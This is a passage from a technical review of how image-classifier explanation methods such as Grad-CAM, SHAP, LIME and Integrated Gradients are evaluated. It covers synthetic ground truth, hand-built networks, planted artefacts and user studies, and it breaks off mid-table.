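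The region is valid only if the rest of the input contains no hint of what is inside it. Zhou and colleagues point out that the dog-and-bird ground truth fails this condition. Its mask cuts the animal out along its outline, and a bamboo forest with a dog-shaped hole still reveals that there was a dog. A map could place all its importance outside the animal while the model was recognising dogs by their contours. They raise the same objection to Yang and Kim's pasted objects.

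### Removing parts and measuring the change

A tester can also train the model first and then measure what it uses. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds* for this purpose, a dataset of 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Because the birds are computer models, the researchers can render the same scene without a given part, such as the beak. The beak's importance is the resulting drop in the network's score for the correct species. If the network has learned to ignore beaks, the score stays the same and the beak's ground-truth importance is zero.

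FunnyBirds is unusual because its designers do not have to decide in advance how important each part is, a feature noted by Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026) in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*. They reviewed 16 ways of creating ground truth for images and found no consensus on how to evaluate explanations. Most of the 16 papers did not analyse earlier proposals.

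Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts in the training images. Otherwise, a bird without a beak would be an unfamiliar input, and the network's score might fall for that reason alone. If the remaining parts fit several species, they labeled all of those species as equally valid.

The researchers tested 24 combinations of models and explanation methods, using two convolutional networks (VGG16 and ResNet-50), a vision transformer and several models designed to be easy to explain. One of their measures was whether each method ranked the five parts in the same order as the removals did. All the methods were weak on this measure, though they tended to find the right areas of the image. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may be poor at judging relative importance, or that a list of separate scores may be too simple a description of the network. BagNet, the model with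 the best overall result, scores small patches of the image separately and combines the scores linearly. A list of scores suits such a model well, so its result gives some support to the second possibility.

Removing one part at a time works best when each part contributes separately. Here are two invented models that give a species a score of 10 or 0 depending on its beak and tail. Each gives 0 if both parts are missing.

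| Rule | Score with both parts | Score without the beak | Score without the tail | Importance of each part by removal | Shapley value of each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Both parts are necessary | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Under the "either" rule, removal tests show neither part as important, a flaw that Zhou and colleagues pointed out. Under the "both" rule, each part gets the full 10 points. A method that computed Shapley values perfectly would disagree with the removal scores in both cases.

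FunnyBirds contains a lot of this redundancy. Its 50 species are a random sample from 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so few of them are near-duplicates. If a bird loses its tail, which has the most variants, the other four parts will fit a second species only about 14% of the time. For the other parts, the figure is lower. An ideal classifier would therefore usually give the same answer when one part is removed. The measured falls reflect how a particular network weighed evidence that it mostly did not need. This is a legitimate thing to measure, but it does not identify which features determine the species.

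Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing parts one at a time assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately, which the real model may not do. They reply that some simplification is unavoidable because the only complete account of a network's causal structure is the network itself. This is a reasonable defence of using the measure as one standard, but it doesn't show that a method is wrong if it divides the credit differently.

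The same team, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, extended the idea to natural photographs in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), using ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes. They divided each photograph into square patches, blanked one patch at a time and compared the drops in the network's score with the patches' attributions. Before the test, they trained the networks further on photographs, half of which had a random patch blanked, so that the test images would resemble the training images. The patches don't follow the outlines of objects, so a network can't infer the class from the shape of the blank area.

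Before the extra training, blanking the patches whose loss did the most damage lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76% to 42%. Afterwards, accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, a drop about a third smaller. Much of the difference probably arose because the original network was reacting to the unfamiliar blank square, though the retrained network may also have learned to make better use of the rest of the image. If so, the ground truth describes the retrained network, not the one the tester started with. The 2024 method also removes only one patch at a time, so, like FunnyBirds, it has difficulty with redundant evidence.

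### Silhouettes, time series and tables

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, take the removal approach beyond colour images. If f(x) is the model's output and x∖Sⱼ is the input without part j, the importance of that part is

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

They apply this to three kinds of data:

- **Binary images** are black-and-white silhouettes of the FunnyBirds. Three of the 50 species differed from others only in colour, so the researchers dropped them.
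- **Time series** come from tracing the outline of each silhouette and recording the distance of every point from the bird's centre. Removing a wing from the picture changes a stretch of the resulting curve.
- **Tables** have three numerical features between 0 and 1, and the label depends on whether a weighted sum of their sines exceeds 0.6. Nothing is "missing" here. The intervention lowers one feature by a single step of 0.01.

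The models' F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1, were 0.89 on silhouettes, 0.63 on time series and 0.98 on tables. With label reassignment, a weak model would be useless, because only high accuracy proves that a model uses the planted feature. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that low accuracy does not matter here, since the interventions reveal what even a weak model responds to. This is true, but a method's success in explaining a weak model's erratic responses may not tell us much about how well it would explain a good model.

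The researchers tested nine methods, counting two versions of one method separately. This table gives the average overlap between each method's explanations and the ground truth, where 1 is perfect. A dash means they did not test the method on that kind of data.

| Method | Binary images | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
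| DeepLIFT (compares the network's activity with that for a reference input) | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP (estimates Shapley values by sampling) | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE (tries many random masks) | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions (Shapley values for stretches of a series) | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE (learns local rules) | – | – | 0.784 |

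No method came close to the ground truth on silhouettes or time series. KernelSHAP almost completely failed on time series, perhaps because it treated each of up to 1,251 time points as a separate feature, or because the researchers gave it only a small set of reference examples to save computing time.

The order of the methods on silhouettes means little. The scores for Gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT vary so much between images that their standard deviations, about 0.43, are larger than their averages. The result for LIME also reverses under a different measure. LIME scored 0.93 and Gradient 0.50 at separating important places from randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance. LIME first divides the picture into segments, which separates the bird from the black background, so it gives the background little or no importance. It does much worse at dividing the importance among the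 parts of the bird.

Gradient scores almost perfectly on tables because it measures the effect of a tiny change, and the intervention was also a tiny change, so the ground truth is itself almost a gradient. A larger change can rank the features differently. The first feature contributes 0.5 × sin(πx₁/2) to the sum and the second 0.25 × sin(πx₂/2). If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the first contributes 0.5 and the second about 0.18. But the sine curve is flat at x₁ = 1, so one step down lowers the first contribution by only about 0.00006, compared with 0.0028 for the second. For a network that follows the formula, the second feature would therefore be about 45 times as important as the first in the ground truth, although it contributes only about a third as much. Setting each feature to zero would reverse the order. Sundararajan and colleagues replaced the gradient with Integrated Gradients because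 of this weakness, but here the researchers judge both methods against a ground truth that shares it.

### Setting the network's weights by hand

The most direct way to know what a network uses is to set its weights by hand instead of training it. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) did this for four small recurrent networks that process text. All five attribution methods he tested produced incorrect heat maps for them.

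Zhang and colleagues did the same for images three years later. Their main network receives a picture with patches of several colours on a dark grey background and reports which of the colours covers the most pixels. It has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, but each layer has a simple job. The basic building block is the function ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Two steps turn it into a detector for a whole number N:

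$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr)$$

$$I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\bigl(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\bigr)$$

The first function is 1 if the whole number x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 only if x equals N, because x must be greater than N − 1 but not greater than N. Three such detectors check the red, green and blue values of a pixel, and another unit responds only if all three match. The rest of the network counts the matching pixels. By design, every pixel in the coloured patches affects the output, and pixels of the same colour affect it equally.

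Tests on this network showed how much some methods depend on their settings. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline, the usual default, but passed with the true background colour. Black has the values (0, 0, 0) and the background (20, 20, 20), a difference that most people would barely see. Integrated Gradients multiplies each score by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so every background pixel gets zero when the baseline is the true background colour. A natural photograph has no such "true" baseline. LIME's results also depended on the algorithm that divided the image into segments. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often got wrong whether they counted for or against the answer.

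Zhang and colleagues also used the network to test the removal tests themselves. They ranked attribution methods by three such tests and compared the rankings with the one from the known ground truth. They then added units that respond to any unfamiliar colour and disturb the counting, to imitate a trained network's erratic reactions to unfamiliar inputs. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

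| Test | Without erratic reactions | With erratic reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (adds pixels in order of importance) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion (removes pixels in order of importance) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (removes random sets of pixels) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Unfamiliar inputs made every test worse and left Insertion with almost no relation to the truth. This supports Hesse and colleagues' decision to train on images with missing parts. But agreement with the truth was far from perfect even without the erratic reactions, so removal tests have other problems too.

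A hand-built network may not resemble the networks that people want to explain. Each number detector has a sharp peak at its target value, which may be harder for gradient-based methods to handle than the smoother responses of a trained network. Zhang and colleagues claim only that if a method fails on their network, it does not work on every network of that general type. Passing the test proves much less than failing it. Their study also does not cover transformers, the design behind most current language models.

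Even a tester who knows the model's weights must still decide how to divide the credit when features interact. The colour network avoids this problem because every matching pixel adds the same amount to a colour's score. If its designers had instead built the invented model that needs either a beak or a tail, they would know exactly how it worked but would still have to decide whether the correct importance of the beak was 0 or 5.

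## Do image explanations find a planted artefact that the model relies on?

Image explanations often find a planted artefact that is small and easy to see. But they spread much of the importance over the rest of the image, and some highlight the artefact almost as strongly in networks that ignore it.

### Five artefacts in bird photographs

In their 2021 experiments, Zhou and colleagues imitated a network that does suspiciously well on a hard task. They first trained a ResNet-34, an image network with 34 layers, on a public collection of bird photographs and picked the four pairs of species that it confused most often. After collecting 1,200 new photographs of each species, they trained fresh networks of the same type to tell two species apart, with one of five artefacts in the images:

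- blur outside a central circle, as from a moving camera
- a dimmer centre, as from poor lighting
- a vertical stripe with shifted colours, as from a faulty conversion between colour formats
- a vertical stripe of random pixels, as from data loss
- a watermark at a random spot within a fixed rectangle

The labels were again random, and only positive images had the artefact. For the 70 networks that passed the accuracy check, the study measured the share of attribution that fell inside the joint effective region, where a correct map should put nearly 100% of it.

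The researchers tested Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from gradients. None consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the importance on regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. At those averages, a pixel inside the region gets about 3.3 times as much importance as one outside. The region would stand out to a viewer, but almost a third of the importance is on pixels that cannot explain the network's accuracy. SHAP's success depended heavily on the type of artefact.

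The maps were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was absent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks detect watermarks and output "negative" by default when they don't find one. LIME has the further difficulty that switching off part of an image can hide a watermark but cannot create one. The maps may therefore mislead a user about why a network gave a negative output.

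A missing artefact may be easier to detect if it always appears in the same place. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a small demonstration in which every training picture of a car, but no picture of a cat, has a white square in the top left corner. The book concludes that when the square is missing, Grad-CAM is more trustworthy than a pixel-level saliency map, because Grad-CAM smooths out noise and the network still responds to that corner.

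### Visibility and degree of reliance

An artefact that people can barely see may still determine a network's output. Zhou and colleagues varied the visibility of each artefact over five levels while keeping its region the same. The watermark's text, for example, ranged from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP gave watermarks with larger text a larger share of the importance, but no other combination of method and artefact showed a consistent trend. SHAP's pattern is unfortunate, since people most need help with the artefacts they would otherwise miss.

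The same concern applies to natural X-rays. *Mask of Truth* used SHAP maps of chest X-rays to show that a network relied on pacemakers to recognise enlarged hearts. But it warns that maps of single images may not reveal shortcuts that affect the whole picture, such as the noise of a particular scanner.

A good method should also give an artefact more importance as the network relies on it more. Zhou and colleagues checked this by explaining each network at several points during training. With random labels, any gain in accuracy on new images must come from the artefact. The share of importance that SHAP gave to watermarks rose most consistently with accuracy, while the trend for other methods and artefacts was weak or noisy.

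Later experiments varied how much models relied on the artefact by changing how many training images had it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) did this for networks that distinguish horses from zebras. It divided each image into 12 segments and used a variant of LRP to rank the segments by importance. When 25% of the images had a watermark, the watermark's average rank was about 2.3, although it changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. With more watermarked images, the effect on accuracy grew to 50 points, but the rank improved only to 1.5.

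The paper presents the high rank at 25% as an early warning that accuracy alone would not give. That seems fair, but it also means that a high rank is a poor measure of how much the network relies on the watermark. Part of the plateau was unavoidable, because no rank can be better than 1.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found a closer match using a different kind of explanation, which traces a prediction back to regions of the training images. The researchers put a red square on training images of sheep and tested the network on sheep without it. As the share of images with the square grew, the network mistook more test sheep for other animals, and the method gave the square more importance.

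### How much credit should a partly useful artefact get?

When the labels are only partly random, the bird also helps to predict them. Zhou and colleagues trained another 120 networks with values of r, the probability of keeping an original label, between 0.5 and 1. They compared the maps with their Shapley-based minimum for the artefact's share.

Suppose r = 0.8 and the network is always right. Without any information, it would be right 50% of the time. If it learns about the artefact first, its accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, a gain of 50 points. If it learns about the bird first, that gets it to 80% at most, and the artefact adds at least 20 points. The average of 50 and 20 is 35, which is 70% of the total gain of 50. For a perfect network, the minimum at any r is therefore

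$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-0.5)+(1-r)\bigr]}{1-0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

All 120 networks were over 95% accurate. For watermarks, SHAP's share fell as r rose, as expected. Gradient also followed the predicted range, but only for images that contained the watermark. The maps did not follow this pattern for the other artefacts, even though SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values. Whether the two species looked alike also made no clear difference, although a network can make more use of the bird when they look different.

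These failures are less serious than those with random labels. SHAP divides the output for one image among its pixels, whereas the bound divides accuracy over a whole dataset between two features, so the two can differ without either being wrong. The bound also counts information in the artefact that the network may not use. At r = 1, a network could recognise every bird without using the watermark, yet the bound would still require at least 50% of the importance to go to the watermark. Zhou and colleagues admit that their definition is somewhat counter-intuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable.

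### Networks that rely on a tag and networks that ignore it

The bird experiments included only networks that used the artefact. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) also included networks that did not. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they planted an artefact in one class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the artefact marked children before puberty. They trained a small six-layer network and a ResNet-50.

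To check which networks relied on the artefact, they defined a spurious score. Let f(x) be the network's answer for an image x without the artefact, x + c the same image with the artefact added, and j the class that had the artefact in training. Then

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl[f(x+c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr]$$

A network counts as "spurious" if its score is above 0.85, and as "normal" if its score is below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts. For example, suppose a network assigns 200 hand X-rays to the four age groups other than "pre-puberty". The network is spurious if adding the tag moves more than 170 of them to "pre-puberty", and normal if each artefact moves fewer than 20 to any class.

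This is a better check than the one in the group's 2020 experiment with birds and dogs, which tested the network on backgrounds without animals. Here, the tag and the hand indicate different answers, and the network's answer matches the tag. The score does not show that the hand has no effect on the answer when the two agree. The ground truth still assigns all the importance to the tag, so a map that also highlights the hand may be penalised unfairly.

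The researchers then made four comparisons:

- **K-SSD** (known spurious signal detection) compares a spurious network's map of an image containing the artefact with the ground truth. A high value means that the method finds the artefact.
- **CCM** (cause-for-concern measure) compares the maps of a spurious and a normal network for an image without the artefact. A high value means that someone who only has such images is unlikely to notice a problem.
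- **FAM** (false alarm measure) compares the maps of a normal and a spurious network for an image with the artefact. A high value means that the two networks look alike even though only one relies on it.
- **FAM-GT** compares a normal network's map of an image containing the artefact with the ground truth for a spurious network. A high value is a sign of false positive attribution.

All four use SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag in hand X-rays:

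| Method | K-SSD | CCM | FAM | FAM-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backprop (a gradient variant that discards negative signals) | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The FAM-GT column shows that the maps also highlighted the tag in networks that did not rely on it. Good K-SSD scores are therefore not enough to show that a method works, although all four methods have them and Guided Backprop has the best. For Gradient, the difference between the two kinds of network was only 0.09. On the dog photographs it was reversed, with 0.71 for the networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for those that didn't. A bright tag on a Gradient map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it.

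The methods mostly missed the blurred background even in networks that relied on it. K-SSD was between 0.13 and 0.21 for the hand X-rays and no higher than 0.35 on any dataset.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on a real model, by training a network that is certain to use a known artefact and checking that the method highlights it. The results for the tag show that this test also needs a second network that ignores the artefact. Without the second network, Gradient would seem to pass on the dog photographs.

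### Are the false alarms really false?

Adding a tag rarely changes a normal network's answer, but it may still shift the network's scores. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) makes this argument about coughs planted in recordings for emotion recognition. When a network had learned to rely on the coughs, the explanations located them with an average AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The explanations also gave the cough some importance in a network trained on the original recordings. The paper considers this reasonable, because that network had probably been trained on very few coughs and the unfamiliar sound may have affected its scores.

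The same could be true of a hospital tag. Measuring how far the tag moves a normal network's scores would show how much of the tag's importance is justified. But novelty cannot be the only reason, since Clark and colleagues also found high importance scores on watermarks in networks trained on images where the watermarks appeared equally often on cats and dogs.

A similar experiment on chest X-rays gave a more favourable result for some methods. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts. They planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted occlusion in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images, and measured the share of the artefact's pixels that were among the 10% of pixels an explanation map ranked highest.

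Of the five methods applied to a ResNet-50, SHAP did best. It was very good at finding tags but did poorly on the bright lines, probably because it scores whole segments of the image and a small tag fits inside one. This segment-based version of SHAP is a different algorithm from the gradient-based version that did well in the bird experiments. Attri-Net, a network that produces a map for each disease and predicts from those maps, was the most consistent overall.

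Guided Backprop scored about the same whether or not the training images had contained the artefact. The study's design makes it hard to tell whether this is another false alarm. Sun and colleagues scored only images for which adding the artefact changed the network's answer, to make sure that it had influenced the prediction. They applied this rule even to networks trained without the artefact, for which they expected a perfect method to score zero. But the artefact had changed those networks' answers in every image scored, so a method was right to highlight it.

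### Can people find an artefact that nobody has told them about?

An engineer checking a network may not know which artefact to look for, or have any images that contain it. CCM simulates this situation by comparing the maps of spurious and normal networks on X-rays without a tag. For three of the methods in the table, CCM was between 0.35 and 0.39, so the maps differed quite a lot. But two normal networks with different random starting points may also produce different maps, and an engineer with a single network would not know whether its map was unusual. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag.

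They also tested this on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants judged a classifier of dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible artefacts and did not tell the other. Participants saw the classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three explanations: SmoothGrad maps, TCAV concept scores, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. These are the median ratings:

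| Explanation | Not told, normal network | Not told, spurious network | Told, normal network | Told, spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who had not been told about artefacts did not reject the spurious network with any of the explanations, although SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered their median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Telling participants about artefacts did not change the median ratings with SmoothGrad. Only those who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the spurious network, with a median rating of 2. TCAV has the advantage that its users could see a score for the artefact itself, because someone must choose the concepts to test.

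The medians are rough enough that, among people who saw no explanations, those who had been warned rated the spurious network higher than the normal one. The study supports the claim that these explanations did not lead people to reject a bad network, but it is too coarse to show that the explanations were useless.

A larger study of 1,150 people, described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), instead tested whether they could predict a classifier's output on seven new images after a short training phase. One task used a biased classifier of huskies and wolves. Participants predicted the output less accurately with uninformative explanations than with none. This suggests that false alarms could do harm, although a person may learn to predict a network's output without being able to say which artefact it uses.

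### Can a trained classifier find what people miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain information about an artefact even if people don't notice it. They replaced the human with a classifier that predicts whether an explanation came from a spurious or a normal network. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means it found no useful information.

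For each artefact, 100 spurious and 100 normal networks were trained from different random starting points. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 networks of each kind and was tested on the other 30 of each. This addresses the problem with CCM because the classifier has to find differences that hold across many networks, not just between two.

The images came from two artificial datasets: dSprites (simple flat shapes) and 3dshapes (computer-generated objects in a room). The artefacts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image. These are the scores for maps made with Integrated Gradients. "Unrelated images" are those from other classes that do not contain the artefact.

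| Artefact | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was almost always right, even when given a map of an image unrelated to the artefact. Lists of influential training images scored between 0.68 and 0.89 across the two datasets, and concept explanations scored between 0.57 and 0.74.

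The paper also casts doubt on the measures used in the X-ray experiments. The researchers invented an ideal method, which highlights a stripe exactly when it should, and a useless one that produces random noise. The ideal method got a K-SSD of 1.00, but the noise got 0.97. CCM and FAM were about 0.99 for both. The Explainer Divergence Score separated them, with 0.82 for the ideal method and 0.51 for the noise.

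This shows that an SSIM value has no fixed meaning, and the labels "weak" and "moderate" may not apply across experiments. SSIM depends on how the maps are scaled, which may explain why noise scored so well here while Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between random images. But their K-SSD values ranged from 0.13 for blur to 0.88 for tags, so the measure distinguished between maps in their experiments. Their comparison of networks that use a tag with networks that ignore it is still informative.

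Cardozo and colleagues show that a classifier can recognise a spurious network after seeing explanations of 140 others, each marked as spurious or normal for the same artefact. An engineer with one network and no idea what is wrong with it has no such examples, and would need to know which artefact to plant in order to create them. Cardozo and colleagues also report that the information in the explanations is often imperceptible to people. Their finding therefore does not overturn the main negative result, but it does refute the stronger claim that the maps contain no trace of an unknown artefact.

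### Looking across many images

Patterns across a whole dataset might reveal an artefact that single maps don't. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for such patterns by grouping their horse maps with a procedure called SpRAy. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) found that SpRAy did not reliably identify shortcuts, especially when they occurred together with features that really belong to the class. The horse watermark may have been an easy case because most horse pictures lacked it, so those that had it could form their own group. The paper's alternative method uses an image generator to change one feature at a time and measures the effect on the tested model's output.

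Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, also object that most audits examine one map at a time and assume that people can see the shortcut. Their method summarises attributions over a dataset and uses correlations between these summaries to find regions linked to a sensitive attribute (a personal characteristic such as sex). This could help with shortcuts too subtle to see in any one image, but the auditor must already suspect the attribute.

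Detection is easier when the explanation only has to identify which kind of input mattered. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tested classifiers that combine images with text, including one for chest X-rays and their reports. Its method, CMA, estimates how much a prediction depends on the image and how much on the text, and flags predictions that depart from the model's usual pattern. It flagged every case in which the model followed a planted shortcut in the image and 73.8% of those with a shortcut in the text, with no false alarms on inputs without a shortcut. A more lenient threshold caught 81.0% of the text shortcuts but raised the false alarm rate to 4.4% on one dataset and 6.7% on the other. The test sets were small, with at most 15 inputs per group. The false alarm rates also cover only inputs without an artefact, whereas the false alarms in the X-ray experiments occurred when a tag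 was visible but the network did not use it.

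## Does the explanation change when the same images are given different labels?

In the X-ray experiments, the networks that relied on a tag had learned from different images than those that ignored it, so their saliency maps could differ for reasons unrelated to the tag. In 2019, Yang and Kim removed this difference by training two networks on the same images and changing only the labels. Most of the maps changed in the right direction, but how much they changed depended on the explanation method, the network and the measure.

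### The images and the removal checks

Yang and Kim's 100,000 composite images form a dataset called Benchmarking Attribution Methods (BAM), which covers every combination of ten object classes and ten scene classes. The researchers scaled each object to between a third and a half the size of the scene and pasted it at a random location. The object network and the scene network are both ResNet-50s pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs.

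To check what each network used, the researchers removed the object from the test images or replaced the scene with plain grey. With ten classes, random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 93.6% |

Zhou and colleagues object that neither network had seen such images in training, so a low score might only show that the images were unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity could explain the two scores near 10%, but not the two above 93%. The low scores also matter less, because every object is equally common in every scene, so guessing the scene from the object would not beat chance on average.

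The object might still shift the scene network's scores without changing its answers. To check, Yang and Kim measured how far the outputs with and without the object diverged, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. The median was about 8 × 10⁻⁸ when the answer stayed the same and 1.0 when it changed. Even a divergence as small as the first can hide a real change in the scores, because probabilities hardly move once a network is almost certain. If the total probability that the network assigns to the wrong scenes rises from one in 100 million to one in 10 million, the odds change tenfold but the divergence is only about 10⁻⁷. Gradient methods usually explain the raw score behind the probability, which would have moved by about 2.3 in this example. An explanation that gives the dog some importance in the scene network could therefore be correct.

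### Three measures of false positive attribution

All three measures use the average importance of the object's pixels. If c is the set of those pixels and eᵢ(f, x) is the importance of pixel i for network f and image x, then

$$g_c(f,x) = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i \in c} e_i(f,x)$$

Yang and Kim count only positive importance, and only images that the network classifies correctly.

The model contrast score (MCS) compares the object network f_o with the scene network f_s. If G is the average of g over many images, then

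$$\text{MCS} = G_c(f_o) - G_c(f_s)$$

The input dependence rate (IDR) uses only the scene network. It compares each image x with the same scene x′ without the object. The pixels under the object then show part of the scene, which the network can use, so they should become more important. Over N pairs of images,

$$\text{IDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\bigl[g_c(f_s,x) < g_c(f_s,x')\bigr]$$

where the bold 1 equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. Random scores would give 50%.

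The input independence rate (IIR) works with any network whose gradients are available. The researchers paste a picture of a dog into an image, then adjust its pixels until the pattern δ leaves the network's output almost unchanged. They do this by minimising

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|^2 - \eta\,\|\delta\|^2 + R$$

The first term keeps the output the same. The second rewards a strong pattern, since otherwise the best solution would be no pattern at all. R keeps the pixel values valid and confines the changes to the dog's region. In one example, the first term was only 0.2 and the dog was still clearly visible. Since the output has not changed, the importance of the region should not change much either:

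$$\text{IIR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\left[0.9 < \frac{g_c(f,\,x+\delta)}{g_c(f,\,x)} < 1.1\right]$$

Yang and Kim chose the 10% limit because people could usually see larger differences in the maps.

Here are invented values of g for four images:

| Image | Object network, with dog | Scene network, with dog | Scene network, without dog | Scene network, with neutral dog pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
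| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The averages of the first two columns of numbers are 0.60 and 0.20, so the MCS is 0.40. The dog is less important than the scenery it covers in every image except the third, so the IDR is 75%. The neutral pattern changes the importance by 20%, 4%, 5% and 50%, so two of the four images are within the limit and the IIR is 50%.

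### A graded test

Yang and Kim also varied how well a dog predicts the scene. They trained ten more scene networks, adding dogs to one scene class for the first network, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. If only bamboo forests have dogs, a dog identifies the scene. If five classes have them, a dog narrows the choice to five, and if all ten do, it doesn't help identify the scene. A good method should therefore give the dog less importance as more classes contain it.

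The researchers checked how much each network relied on the dog by removing it from the pictures of bamboo forests. When only bamboo forests had dogs, accuracy on that class fell from 97% to 78%. The drop was 14 to 21 percentage points when five or fewer of the ten classes had dogs, and close to zero when seven or more did. They measured how closely each method's MCS followed these drops, always using the network with dogs in all ten classes for comparison.

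This test is coarse because the networks' reliance on the dog drops in one big step. A method can do well by separating the networks that used the dog from those that hardly did, even if it cannot rank the networks within each group. There was also only one network at each level, so random differences in training may have affected the result.

### Which methods changed

Yang and Kim tested six attribution methods and the concept method TCAV. Grad-CAM and TCAV had the highest MCS and followed the falls in accuracy most closely. The other methods changed much less. Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed, and the dog's edges stayed visible in them even when the dog was useless for the task.

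Grad-CAM and Gradient did best on IDR. They also did better on IIR than the other attribution methods, which wrongly highlighted the neutral dog pattern in over 80% of the images. But Gradient did poorly on MCS. Yang and Kim conclude that the best method depends on which mistakes a user most needs to avoid.

They also question the common practice of multiplying importance scores by pixel values or, in Integrated Gradients, by each pixel's difference from a baseline. A visible pattern can then change the map even if the network doesn't respond to it.

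The IIR result may overstate the problem, because an unchanged output doesn't prove that every part of the pattern is irrelevant. Suppose the dog's ears raise the score for "bedroom" by 2 and its legs lower it by 2. A correct map would show both effects, but Yang and Kim count only positive importance, so they would see an increase and record a mistake.

### Repeating the test on more images

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with 53 object classes, 100 scene classes and about 2.6 million training images. It tested two types of network, ResNet-50 and VGG16, and added Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation (CEBP) to the comparison. CEBP traces the evidence for a class back through the network and subtracts the evidence against it.

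Each ratio in this table is the object's average importance in the object network divided by its average importance in the scene network. Li and colleagues defined IDR the opposite way from Yang and Kim, so the percentages here are converted to Yang and Kim's definition. Higher values are better throughout the table.

| Method | MCS, ResNet-50 | Ratio, ResNet-50 | IDR, ResNet-50 | MCS, VGG16 | Ratio, VGG16 | IDR, VGG16 |
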